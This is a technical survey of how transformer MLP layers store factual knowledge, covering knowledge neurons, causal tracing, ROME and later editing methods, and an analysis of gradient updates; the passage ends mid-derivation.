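# Where the MLP layers of language models store knowledge, and how training changes it

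## What an MLP layer is and how a training step changes it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all large ones are transformers, an architecture from 2017 that alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer" or FFN instead.) A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many researchers think the weights of the MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. This view rests mainly on experiments in which researchers disable or alter part of a trained model and check which facts it can still complete.

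Training stores knowledge in the weights through a very long series of small changes, and there is no record of which change stored which fact.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of *d* numbers for each. These vectors then pass through the layers, and the vector at a given token position and depth is called the hidden state of that position. An attention layer computes, for each position, a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones, so "Paris" can affect a prediction three words later.

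Neither kind of layer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write the step from one transformer block to the next as

$$X^{l+1} = X^l + \mathrm{Attn}(X^l) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Attn}(X^l) + X^l),$$

leaving out some normalisation. After the last block an output matrix *D* turns the hidden state into one score per token of the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The adding matters for any question about location: a late layer can use what an early layer put into the stream, and two layers far apart can both push the prediction towards the same word.

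### The MLP layer

In the original design the layer is two matrices with a simple function between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xW_1)W_2$$

Here *x* is the hidden state at one position. The first matrix, *W*₁, maps its *d* numbers to a longer list of *d*ₘ numbers, often four times as many. The function *f* acts on each of these separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second matrix, *W*₂, maps the result back to *d* numbers. Without *f*, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The layer operates on one position at a time, so it can use information from the rest of the sentence only if attention has already brought it into *x*.

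Most current models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several, and the one that spread is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid (a function that runs from 0 to 1), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Two matrices now replace the first matrix, and *W*_down is the new name for the second. To keep the parameter count the same as in the two-matrix design, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his experiments. The gated layers predicted held-out text slightly better, but he offered no explanation for the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

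In the original design, an attention layer has 4*d*² weights and an MLP layer has 8*d*². This is the source of the often repeated figure that MLP layers hold two-thirds of a model's weights, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives in its opening. The share has not changed much. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B has 64 MLP layers with *d* = 5,120 and a hidden width of 17,408, according to *QuLoC* (2026). Each layer has three matrices of that size, or about 267 million weights. The total is 17.1 billion, about 63% of the model's nominal 27 billion.

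The largest Qwen3.5 model splits each MLP layer into 512 smaller networks, or experts, and about 11 of them process any one token. As a result, only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters are active at a time (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In such a model, only a small and changing selection of each layer's MLP weights processes the word "Paris".

### Neurons, keys and values

Each of the *d*ₘ hidden units in an MLP layer is a neuron. Counting them as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does, layers times hidden width, Qwen3.5-27B has about 1.1 million. A neuron owns two weight vectors of length *d*. One is its column in the first matrix, its key *k*ᵢ. The other is its row in the second matrix, its value *v*ᵢ. With these names the formula for the layer becomes a sum over neurons:

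$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The layer takes the dot product of the hidden state *x* with each neuron's key, applies *f* to get that neuron's activation, multiplies the neuron's value by the activation, and adds up the results. For example, suppose *x* = (1, 2) and the layer has two neurons, with ReLU as *f*. The first neuron has key (1, 0) and value (0, 3), and the second has key (0, −1) and value (5, 5). The dot products are 1 and −2, so the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1 · (0, 3) + 0 · (5, 5) = (0, 3).

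Geva and colleagues built a research programme on this reading of the layer, which *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits to the inventors of the transformer. This reading compares the layer to a key-value memory, an older kind of network that looks up an input among stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values. The only formal difference is that the older memory scales its coefficients to sum to one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same sum. But the sum is an identity that holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it cannot by itself show that a key responds to anything in particular or that a value contains a fact.

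In a gated layer, a neuron has two vectors on the input side, one in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix, and the two together form its key. Its activation can also be clearly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the neuron's value.

Papers on model editing, the practice of changing single facts in a trained model, use "key" and "value" differently. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the whole list of activations the key and the layer's whole output the value. The second matrix alone is then an associative memory, meaning a matrix that returns a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. The arithmetic is the same under both usages, but "key" here means a vector computed for each token rather than weights that change only during training steps.

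### How a training step changes the weights

The loss measures the model's error during training. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back through the layers from the output. At each layer and token position, it produces an error vector, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. It computes the gradient for each weight matrix from the error vectors and the matrix's inputs.

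Plain gradient descent then moves every weight a short way against its gradient:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The learning rate *η* sets how far the weights move, and the resulting change to the matrix is its weight update. In practice the gradient is an average over a batch of texts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on batches of 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. A sentence about Paris supplies only a few of those tokens. The learning rate peaks at 0.0003, and training on 5.93 trillion tokens works out to roughly 1.4 million steps.

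Few large models use the plain rule. The common choice is Adam or a close relative of it, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (*m*) and one of its squared gradient (*s*), and moves the weight by

$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon}$$

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full rule also corrects both averages for their start at zero.) Under Adam a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large steady gradient, and each step carries a remnant of earlier batches. So the update that a matrix receives is not simply a multiple of the current gradient. Katz and colleagues, like much of the theory, analyse the plain rule, and what they derive carries over to a model trained with Adam only in part.

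Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, teaches the model to predict a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set to teach it a task, a style or some new facts. Fine-tuning can change all the weights or very few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen matrix *W* and trains only an addition to it, the product *AB* of two thin matrices. Their inner dimension *r* caps the rank of the addition, which is the number of independent directions it can have. In an example from *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), LoRA with *r* = 180 on the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.2-1B trains 127 million weights out of a total of 1.36 billion, which includes the added ones. Any new fact the model learns this way will be in the added matrices because nothing else can change, so finding it there is not evidence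 of where unrestricted training would have put it.

### The logit lens

A vector of 5,120 numbers means nothing to a human reader. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes it legible by treating it as if it were the final hidden state. One applies the model's last normalisation and its output matrix and reads off a ranking of the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LL}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(x)\,D)$$

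The lens can be applied to any vector of length *d*. Geva and colleagues used a similar method, without the normalisation, on the values of neurons, and Katz and colleagues apply the lens to error vectors. If "France" is at the top of the list of tokens for a neuron's value, the neuron pushes the prediction towards "France" when its activation is positive. When the activation is negative, which gated layers allow, the neuron pushes the prediction away from "France" and towards the tokens at the bottom of the list.

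The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, an assumption Geva and colleagues describe as naïve. Vectors from early layers often give lists that make no sense. This is only weak evidence that the vectors carry no information, because later layers may not have transformed them yet. Other researchers have trained translations from early layers to the last one to account for this, but that adds a learned component whose contribution is hard to separate from the vector's.

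### What counts as a fact

Studies of stored knowledge need to test hundreds of facts, so they usually write each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is located in, France). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took their triples from CounterFact, a dataset that supplies for each triple a prompt ("Paris is located in"), paraphrases ("Paris is situated in") and neighbouring subjects with the same correct object, such as Marseille. They kept only facts that their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, completed correctly, because there is otherwise nothing to locate. This left 652 facts.

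A model knows a fact, then, if it completes the prompt with the object. Researchers can require the object to be the single most likely next token, record its probability, or accept it anywhere among the most likely tokens. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, count an answer as right if it is among the five most likely next tokens, because a model may begin an actor's name with "Rob" or "Robert", or put "the" first when it is unsure. They regard their scores as a lower bound, since a different prompt might elicit facts that theirs missed. Testing with paraphrased prompts guards against the opposite error of crediting a model with a fact when it has only learned one wording.

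All of this covers a narrow kind of knowledge, facts that can be written as triples. Results about capitals or film casts may not extend to grammar, arithmetic or the ability to follow an argument, which don't take that form.

### Three meanings of "where"

Asking where a model stores a fact can mean asking which weights it uses to recall the fact, which weights training changed when the model learned it, or which weights we could change, leaving the rest alone, to give the model the fact.

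A toy model with four weights shows how the answers differ. After "Paris is located in", it gives "France" the score *uv* + *w* and "Italy" a fixed score of 1. Pretraining has left *u* = 1, *v* = 0 and *w* = 0, so the model answers "Italy". The fourth weight, *t*, affects only how well the model predicts the word "located" earlier in the sentence. We train the model on "Paris is located in France" for one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.6, and assume that the loss falls by one for every point that "France" gains. The derivative of the "France" score is *u* = 1 with respect to *v*, 1 with respect to *w*, and *v* = 0 with respect to *u*. The step therefore raises *v* and *w* to 0.6 and leaves *u* unchanged. It also changes *t*, because "located" is in the training sentence. "France" now scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the model answers "France".

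The trained model uses *u*, *v* and *w*, because setting any one of them to zero lowers the score to 0.6 or less. Training changed *v*, *w* and *t*, but raising only *w* to 1.2 in the pretrained model would have been enough, and so would raising only *v*.

The answer to the third question also depends on whether one can choose a weight's new value or must copy the trained one. Changing either *v* or *w* alone suffices if its new size can be chosen freely, but copying only the trained *w*, 0.6, into the pretrained model leaves "Italy" ahead. Model editing computes new weights, while weight grafting, the method of Nief and colleagues, copies only trained ones. Grafting can also be limited to chosen token positions. This matters because a model applies the same MLP matrices at every position, but a fact may need the trained weights only while the model reads "Paris". Much work on editing assumed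 that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. In the toy model, that advice would not pick out a single weight, and it would allow changing *u*, which has no effect on its own while *v* is zero.

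## Tests on trained models: which weights a fact depends on

Most of the evidence that MLP layers store facts comes from experiments on models that had finished training. The best known of these experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023. They used models of up to 6 billion parameters (GPT-J), all with the two-matrix MLP layer that gated versions have since replaced. Researchers still use their methods and dispute their conclusions.

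### What keys respond to and what values promote

The sum over neurons is valid for random weights too, so finding out whether trained keys respond to anything recognisable took an experiment. Geva and colleagues ran one in 2020 on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a little over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer at random. They then ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and, for each of the 160 neurons, kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. Graduate students searched each set of 25 for patterns, counting only those that occurred at least three times.

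Every key had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns involved wording, often just a shared last word. Topics were more common from layer 10 on.

The team used the output matrix to find each value's top token, then compared it with the word that came next in the key's strongest trigger text. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are linked, but even at the top of the model the top token doesn't match in more than 96% of neurons. Values with the most confident top tokens did better. Of the hundred most confident, 46 had a top token that followed at least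 one of the key's 50 strongest trigger texts.

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are also only a small share of the texts in which it is active. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value in the layer. When it did match one, the token was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time. A content word such as "France" would therefore usually come from a sum of many values, none of which ranks it first.

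The evidence so far is correlational. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) also tested what happens when values are changed. It treated the output of each MLP layer as an adjustment to the model's current ranking of next tokens and split the adjustment into the contributions of single values. Many of these values promoted groups of words with a theme that people could name. The team then used the values to steer GPT-2 and cut its toxic output by almost half, so at least some values have the effect that their word lists suggest. This does not show that a value can hold a specific fact, such as a country's capital, because toxicity is a matter of tone and topic.

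More recent work has compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into more readable components. The finding stated in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the plain key-value reading is still a fairly good way to label neurons.

### Switching off the neurons behind one fact

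Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that individual facts depend on. They used BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They tested it on 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with each fact worded in several ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

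They gave every neuron a score for every prompt. Write *ā* for the neuron's normal activation at the blank and *P*(*a*) for the probability of the right answer when one forces the activation to be *a*. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha,$$

which they approximated in 20 steps. As written, the formula varies one neuron at a time, and the integral then comes to *P*(*ā*) − *P*(0), the probability the answer loses when that neuron alone goes silent. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.37 without the neuron, the score is 0.03.

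For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. From these, they kept only the neurons that recurred in about 70% of a fact's wordings, reasoning that a neuron tied to one phrasing has more to do with grammar or vocabulary than with the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Because they adjusted the 70% threshold up or down until the average fell between two and five, that figure doesn't measure how concentrated facts are. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two with different relations shared 0.09.

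Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so an answer at 0.50 would drop to about 0.36. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen simply for being highly active lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The test is somewhat circular because the score used to choose a fact's neurons already measures roughly what zeroing them does. Most of the probability remains after zeroing, so the model must recall the fact largely by other means.

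Their test on web text avoids the circularity. They collected sentences containing both the subject and the object, masked the object, and measured the neurons' activation. The average was 0.485, compared with 0.019 for sentences containing only the subject and about zero for random text. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the sentences that activated the neurons most stated the fact, while those that activated them least mentioned both places but not the relation.

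They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old object's embedding from the values of these few neurons and adding eight times the new one's. The new object became BERT's top answer in 34% of cases. The same operation on random neurons never succeeded. They then tried to erase whole relations by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled BERT's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) on that relation and raised it by 1% on other relations. For places of work, perplexity on other relations rose by about 10%.

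### Causal tracing

Scoring neurons one by one ignores the route that a fact takes through the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for following it, causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run gives "Seattle", and they save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", after which the model usually gets the city wrong. The last run repeats the corrupted one but puts a single clean hidden state back, at one token position and one layer. The gain in the probability of "Seattle" is the indirect effect of that state:

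$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{corrupted, state restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from them. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the rest of the sentence.

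Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. As a further check, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that later MLP layers could not respond to it. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states higher up kept most of its effect. Freezing attention made no such difference. So the middle MLP layers turn a clean representation of "Space Needle" into one from which the model can produce "Seattle".

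The method is coarse because in practice, as Hase and colleagues explain, researchers restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers at once. It also measures hidden states and outputs, so any conclusion about weights is an inference.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested the inference by changing the weights. They hypothesized that the second matrix of a middle layer works as an associative memory. It receives a list of activations that identifies the subject and returns a vector carrying the information the model has stored about it. In work on editing, "key" means that list of activations and "value" means the layer's whole output. If the hypothesis is right, storing a single new key-value pair should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They named the method ROME, for rank-one model editing.

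The new key *k*\* is the average activation list at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random lead-ins. The new value *v*\* comes from an optimisation that leaves the weights alone. It searches for the output vector which, put in place of the layer's real output at that token, makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not turn into something else. The weight change then follows in closed form:

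$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*W* is the second matrix, written here to multiply a column of activations from the left, and *C* records which activations tend to occur together in a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Of all the changes to *W* that achieve this, the formula gives the one that changes the layer's output on ordinary text least, measured by squared error.

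A case with two neurons shows what *C* does. Let *W* be the identity matrix, *k*\* = (1, 1) and *v*\* = (3, 1), so the output must change by (2, 0). Suppose *C* is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, meaning that the second neuron's average squared activation on ordinary text is four times the first's. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (1, 0.25) and Λ = (1.6, 0). The edit adds 1.6 to the weight from the first neuron and only 0.4 to the weight from the second. Without *C*, both weights would have changed by 1, which would have disrupted the other uses of the more active second neuron more.

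CounterFact, a dataset built for this test, has 21,919 records, each with a false object to insert. The following table gives results for 7,500 of these records on GPT-2 XL, with one fact edited at a time. An edit succeeds if the false object becomes more probable than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, the true object should remain more probable.

| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Succeeds on paraphrases (%) | Neighbours stay correct (%) |
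|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also inserts the fact, but it either changes what the model says about similar subjects or fails to carry over to other wordings. ROME avoids both problems. The edited model also used the false fact when writing free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before the edit. Fifteen volunteers rated ROME's texts as more consistent with the inserted fact than those from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

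Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored in those layers. But a successful edit shows only that changing those weights can give the model a fact. The agreement between the editing and tracing results, both of which are averages, is rather weak evidence that the model used the same weights to recall "Seattle".

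### What attention adds to recall

Causal tracing suggests that the middle MLP layers recall the fact and attention then copies it to the end of the sentence. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined the second step in detail in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

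"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" mainly used experiments that blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, over a window of layers. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the last position takes in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

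By then the subject's hidden state has changed a lot. The team applied the logit lens to it and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" the list includes Marvel, Stark and armor. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, far higher than for the embeddings of the subject's tokens. When they zeroed the output of ten early MLP layers at that position, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers in a row is a crude test that may push the hidden state into a region where the model doesn't work as usual, but that can't easily explain why the share fell so much more for the MLP layers than for attention.

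The early MLP layers therefore add a wide range of associations to the subject's hidden state before the model has processed the words that specify which one is needed. Attention seems to do most of the selecting. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000, so attention was not merely passing on a token that was already prominent.

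Some of the mapping from subject to answer is also in the attention weights. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, each with its own matrices. Among the cases where attention produced the answer, the matrices of a single head already ranked the answer among the top ten tokens for a token of the subject in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. About 150 heads in GPT-2 XL did this for at least one fact.

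The 2023 experiments support the view that recall depends on the connections between components, and that no part has the fact by itself. Without the MLP layers, the subject's hidden state lacks most of its associations, and attention is needed to bring the right one to the last position. When Geva and colleagues fed attention the subject's hidden states from early layers, it produced the answer up to 50% less often. The early MLP layers still seem to supply most of the content in these two models, which fits a weaker version of the view that the early and middle MLP layers are the region for facts. The results count against the stronger claim that a fact is in the MLP layers and nowhere else.

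### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, editing that layer should work best. Meng and colleagues had compared averages, but Hase and colleagues tested this for individual facts. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, they computed the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at nine layers between 1 and 28. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers, such as 16 to 20, than the ones editing methods usually change, which are layers 4 to 9.

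The edits still worked. At layer 6, the standard choice for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explains 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 94.8%.

Nearly all of ROME's edits succeeded, which may have left little variation to predict. ROME moved the probability of the new object by 99% of the possible amount at layer 6 and by over 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset and with another method of localisation.

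They also changed the task to bring it closer to tracing, with versions that erased the fact, amplified it, or restored the model's right answer when the subject was noisy. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from the noisy-subject version, which is almost the tracing procedure itself. Tracing explained little even for erasing, which would seem to require knowing where the fact is.

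Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, which is also where ROME edits work best on average. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where information about a fact appears during a run, and an edit elsewhere can override it.

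A defender of ROME could even claim the result as support, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. They based this partly on evidence that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that reordering does great damage, so they find their own explanation puzzling. Neither paper settles whether the middle layers are interchangeable in this way. Either way, the result contradicts the practical assumption that one should locate a fact and then edit it there.

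### Patterns or knowledge

Another objection concerns what the edits change, even if they work. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for the neurons in BERT that favour the correct form. They found one neuron common to "this" and "that" and another common to "these" and "those". The method therefore locates grammatical number at least as neatly as a fact such as the capital of Ireland. Few people would call a rule of agreement a fact about the world, yet a handful of neurons is equally good evidence that BERT stores either one.

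Silencing these neurons shifted word probabilities but seldom changed which word was most likely. Niu and colleagues also report that the neurons the method finds tend to respond to superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

Niu and colleagues proposed stricter tests for ROME. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked what Rome is the capital of. If it answers that a dentist treats toothache, it should give the same answer for tooth pain. ROME failed both kinds of test. They also cite an earlier study by Yao and colleagues, which tested whether edits carry over to their consequences. For example, after an edit that someone studied at Harvard, the model should place his university in Boston. Editing methods passed this kind of test about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rephrasings. Niu and colleagues conclude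 that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which can often be interpreted but don't amount to knowledge.

The failure on reversed questions is weak evidence against ROME's own account. A memory indexed by subject would show the same failure, since changing the entry for Canada leaves the entry for Rome untouched. Meng and colleagues had already listed it among the method's limits, noting that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse sentence need separate edits. Dai and colleagues can answer the objection about word co-occurrence with their web sentences, in which "Dublin" and "Ireland" together did little to activate the neurons unless the sentence was about the capital.

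The synonym failure is harder to answer. If the new value represented tooth pain as a concept, the edit should also carry over to "toothache". But ROME optimises for one particular word, so its entry may be more tied to that word than one learned in training, where the same fact appears in many phrasings. The failure would then reflect a flaw in the edit rather than in what the model had learned itself.

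Part of the dispute is about what "knowledge" means. ROME inserts knowledge if completing a prompt and its paraphrases is enough to count as knowing a fact. But if knowing a fact also includes drawing its obvious consequences, ROME mostly inserts a strong tendency to output "Paris" after "Space Needle". The experiments fit both descriptions, but the second is safer to use when predicting what an edited model will do.

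### Later editing methods and newer models

Carrying the editing view over to gated layers takes little work. Liang and colleagues take as the key whatever the gate and up matrices jointly produce, and the down matrix then maps it to a value exactly as before, so that the formula for ROME applies unchanged. What later methods altered was the number of edits. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, stores a batch of associations at once and gives up the demand that each be exact. With *K*₀ for the keys to preserve, and *K*ₑ and *V*ₑ for the new keys and values, it minimises

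$$\lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_E - V_E\|^2,$$

where *λ* sets how much protection old associations get. AlphaEdit, from 2024, is stricter about the old ones. It allows only changes that have no effect at all on the keys in *K*₀. (Katz and colleagues took a different direction, with an edit that needs only a single forward pass.)

Such protection leaves fewer directions free for new edits. Suppose keys have 10 entries and the ones to preserve in a first domain span 6 dimensions, leaving 4 free. A second domain whose keys span 5 dimensions leaves 5 free. If the two sets together span 9, only 1 direction is safe for both. Liang and colleagues express this loss as a conflict index, here 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. They edited models in one domain after another, including facts, safety behaviour and sentiment classification, and found that existing methods, including AlphaEdit, often lost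 the earlier edits. Some pairs of domains were compatible, while others interfered badly. Editing compatible domains one after another and loosening the protection for the domains that conflicted most improved the final results on three models. These findings are what one would expect if the second matrix stores a great many associations on top of each other, and they make it still less plausible that each fact has a separate place.

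*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for knowledge neurons in a model that processes images as well as text. Suppressing the neurons its method selected reduced the target knowledge more than suppressing those selected by an earlier method, but did slightly more harm to other knowledge.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) more seriously challenges the claim that early and middle MLP layers supply most of what recall needs. It compares model families by intervening on attention and MLP layers during recall. In the GPT-based models, the early MLP layers played a key part, which fits the 2023 experiments of Geva and colleagues. In models based on Qwen, attention mattered more, even though MLP layers hold most of the weights in those models too. Gating, which Qwen has and the older GPT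 models lack, may explain the difference, but the families also differ in training data and other details of design, and the comparison does not separate these. The claim is well supported for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but still open for the kind of model most people use today.

All these experiments examine trained weights, and none of them can show how training produced those weights. For example, ROME makes GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris with one calculated change to one matrix. The model may have originally learned "Seattle" through a similarly concentrated change or through thousands of tiny ones spread over every layer, and switching neurons off afterwards could give much the same result in either case. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the weight updates themselves.

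## What one gradient step writes into an MLP layer

Each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium holds about 4.2 million weights, and one gradient step on the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" changes nearly all of them. The change can be described with far fewer numbers, because the gradient of each matrix is a sum of six terms, one for each of the prompt's six tokens, and each term is the product of two vectors. In *Backward Lens* (EMNLP 2024), Katz and colleagues worked out what these vectors contain and showed that a person can read some of them as words.

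### One pair of vectors per token

Take a weight matrix *W* that turns an input *x* into an output *z* = *xW* at one token position. The weight in row *a* and column *b* affects only entry *b* of the output, and its influence there is proportional to entry *a* of the input. Let *δ* be the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to *z*. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ab}} = x_a\,\delta_b, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^{\top}\delta.$$

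This product of a column and a row is called an outer product. If *x* = (1, 2) and *δ* = (3, −1), the gradient has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Every row is a multiple of the error vector *δ* and every column is a multiple of the input *x*, so the matrix has rank one.

The model applies the same matrix at every position, so a text of *n* tokens contributes *n* outer products, and they add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

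A sum of *n* rank-one matrices has rank at most *n*. Other researchers had already noticed that the gradients of MLP layers have low rank, but Katz and colleagues explained why for a whole sequence and predicted the rank. For the Messi prompt, the rank can't exceed six, though the matrix could have a rank of 1,024. Researchers can therefore study six inputs or six error vectors, instead of 4,096 separate changes, to find out what the step writes into a layer's 4,096 neurons.

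The bound does not limit the gradient's rank in pretraining. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, like that of Olmo 3, the gradient of each MLP weight matrix is a sum of 4.2 million outer products of inputs and error vectors. The matrix has only a few thousand rows and columns, so the sum can have full rank.

### From the prediction to the error vector

Katz and colleagues study edits. They take a prompt, choose a target word that the model should give as its answer, and compute the loss for that one prediction at the last position. Write *s*ₖ for the score of token *k*, *p*ₖ for its probability and *t* for the target. The loss is

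$$L = -\log p_t = -s_t + \log \sum_k e^{s_k},$$

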